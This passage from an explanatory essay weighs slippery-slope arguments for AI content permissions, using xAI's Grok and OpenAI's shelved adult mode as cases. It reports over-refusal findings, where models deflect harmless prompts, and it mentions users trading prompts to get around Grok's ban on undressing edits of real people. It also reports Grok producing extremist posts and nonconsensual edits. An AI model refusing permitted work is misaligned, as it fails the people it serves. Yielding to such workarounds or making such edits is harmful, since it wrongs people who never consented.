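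Users test clear limits too. After xAI banned revealing edits of real people in January 2026, users traded prompts for getting around the ban, according to Virginia's lawsuit. But a clear rule lets the developer recognize a successful workaround as a fault and fix it. Under the older rule, an employee who saw a bikini edit could not have been sure whether Grok had done anything wrong.

### Reasons to doubt the slope

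If Musk's preference for fewer limits led to both the jokes and Spicy mode, forbidding the jokes would not have prevented Spicy mode. An early permission can still be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause later ones. Volokh defends what he calls an ad hominem heuristic, which is suspicion of small proposals from people known to want much larger ones. A regulator could similarly treat xAI's advertising as a sign of what the company might do next. That is a reason to watch the company closely, but a poor reason to forbid the first permission, since a ban would remove the sign without changing the company's intention.

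Another problem is that people study Grok because it failed. Suppose five out of 100 permissive developers would have a scandal as bad as Grok's, compared with two out of 100 strict ones. Permissiveness would then more than double the risk, but 95 permissive developers would have no such scandal and would attract little attention. Someone who studied only one of the five failures could not tell whether the rate among permissive developers was 5 percent or 50 percent.

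Grok also went for long periods without a comparable incident. Eighteen months passed between its launch and the "white genocide" replies, and those came from steering. The permission to make politically incorrect claims returned in July 2025 without another outbreak on the scale of 8 July. But quiet periods are weaker evidence than they seem. If Grok had a 5 percent chance of a serious scandal every month, the chance of getting through 18 months without one would be:

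0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

Until December 2024, only paying subscribers could use Grok, so some of its early mistakes may simply have gone unnoticed.

Finally, xAI tightened its limits in May 2025, July 2025 and January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a slide can't be reversed. Volokh allows for this, noting that a first step can provoke its opponents and make the next one less likely. Grok's images helped to produce a European ban on nudification tools that also covers xAI's competitors. But xAI tightened its limits only after people had been harmed and the press or governments had become involved, so its experience suggests that a company can reverse a slide, but not that it will do so before people are harmed.

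### What a permission costs

Whether to allow something despite a possible slope depends on how much good it does, how bad the feared outcome is, and how much likelier the permission makes it. Volokh asks roughly these questions. They can be put into a formula:

cost of permitting A = [P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × harm of B

Here P stands for probability. The subtraction matters because B might happen anyway. For example, a strict chatbot can also be steered into making political claims, so not all of that risk should be attributed to a permissive policy.

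Suppose that permitting offensive jokes has a benefit of 10, in whatever units one likes, and that an outbreak of extremist posts would do harm of 200. Without the jokes, the chance of an outbreak is 2 percent. If permitting them raises it to 5 percent, the cost is:

(0.05 − 0.02) × 200 = 6

The permission is then worth having, with 4 to spare. If it raises the chance to 10 percent, the cost is:

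(0.10 − 0.02) × 200 = 16

The permission now does more harm than good, by 6. The two balance at a rise of five percentage points, to 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people may disagree about such a permission. Two people could agree on how valuable the jokes are and how horrific the posts are, yet reach opposite conclusions because one expects 5 percent and the other 10.

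The Grok case can't settle which of them is right, because one company's history isn't enough to estimate either probability. It does help in estimating the harm of B, which was easier to underestimate before Grok's scandals. It also shows that the probabilities can change. If testing every change to the prompt cut the risk under the permissive policy from 10 percent to 4, the expected harm from permitting the jokes would fall from 16 to 4, and they would be worth permitting as long as the testing cost less than 6.

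The formula doesn't suit the bikini edits, because the harm came from permitted output and nobody had to predict a second step. LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* warns that causal slope arguments persuade people even when the details are vague or missing, and that a better argument for the same conclusion is usually available. The better argument here is that editing a woman's photograph to undress her without her consent wrongs her, whether or not anything worse follows.

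Adding up benefits and harms also hides who receives them. Users enjoyed Grok's looser limits and xAI gained their attention, while most of the harm fell on people who had never asked Grok for anything. A permission can be unfair to those people even if its total benefits exceed its total harms.

### The cost of refusing too much

Part of the benefit in such a calculation comes from avoiding over-refusal, which recent research shows does harm. *PersonaHate* describes one such harm. Researchers who build software to detect hate speech need examples of it, and they increasingly ask language models to write them. When safety training makes the models refuse, the researchers get less usable data, and it can be skewed towards the groups and expressions that the models are willing to write about. The software may then be worse at protecting other groups from abuse.

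Mushtaq and colleagues measured over-refusal, shown in the last column of the table above. The original Qwen deflected about half of the harmless prompts in their test. With its safety refusals removed, it deflected about a tenth, a large improvement for ordinary users. But it also refused only 13 of 100 cybersecurity requests that it should have refused, down from 93. When examples of proper refusals were added to the training, it refused 55 of the cybersecurity requests and deflected 18 harmless prompts. Better training can therefore improve the tradeoff, but it did not eliminate it in this experiment.

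Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 16 models wrongly refused ordinary tasks when given personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. Some personas caused more false refusals in some models. The effect was smaller in more capable models, and the paper concludes that earlier work had probably overestimated it. That helps the argument against permissive policies, since part of their benefit may be to reduce a problem that better models have less of anyway.

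### OpenAI's plan for adult content

xAI was not the only company that wanted to relax its limits. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, under the principle of treating "adult users like adults". Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026.

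The design of OpenAI's adult mode avoided the worst of Grok's problems. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI intended to limit the mode to text, partly to keep nonconsensual sexual images off its platform. Users could still have written stories about real people, but they could not have made fake photographs of them. OpenAI would have kept much of the benefit of permitting erotica while greatly reducing the chance of one serious harm.

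It had more trouble keeping children out. According to the same report, OpenAI's age-estimation software misclassified 12 percent of minors as adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports complaints from adults whom ChatGPT had wrongly identified as teenagers. Making the software stricter would keep out more children but also wrongly restrict more adults.

People inside OpenAI disagreed about the plan. Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, spoke out against it and was later fired. OpenAI said it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition. The company first delayed the mode and then, in March 2026, put it on indefinite hold. It said that other work had a higher priority and that it still believed in treating adults like adults.

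Thubron suggests that the outcry over Grok gave OpenAI's investors good reason to worry about ChatGPT's adult mode. If the outcry influenced OpenAI's decision, one company's permitting such content made another less likely to permit it, which is the reverse of a slippery slope. But OpenAI had also scrapped its video app Sora less than a week earlier and given the same reason, so the official explanation may be complete. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.
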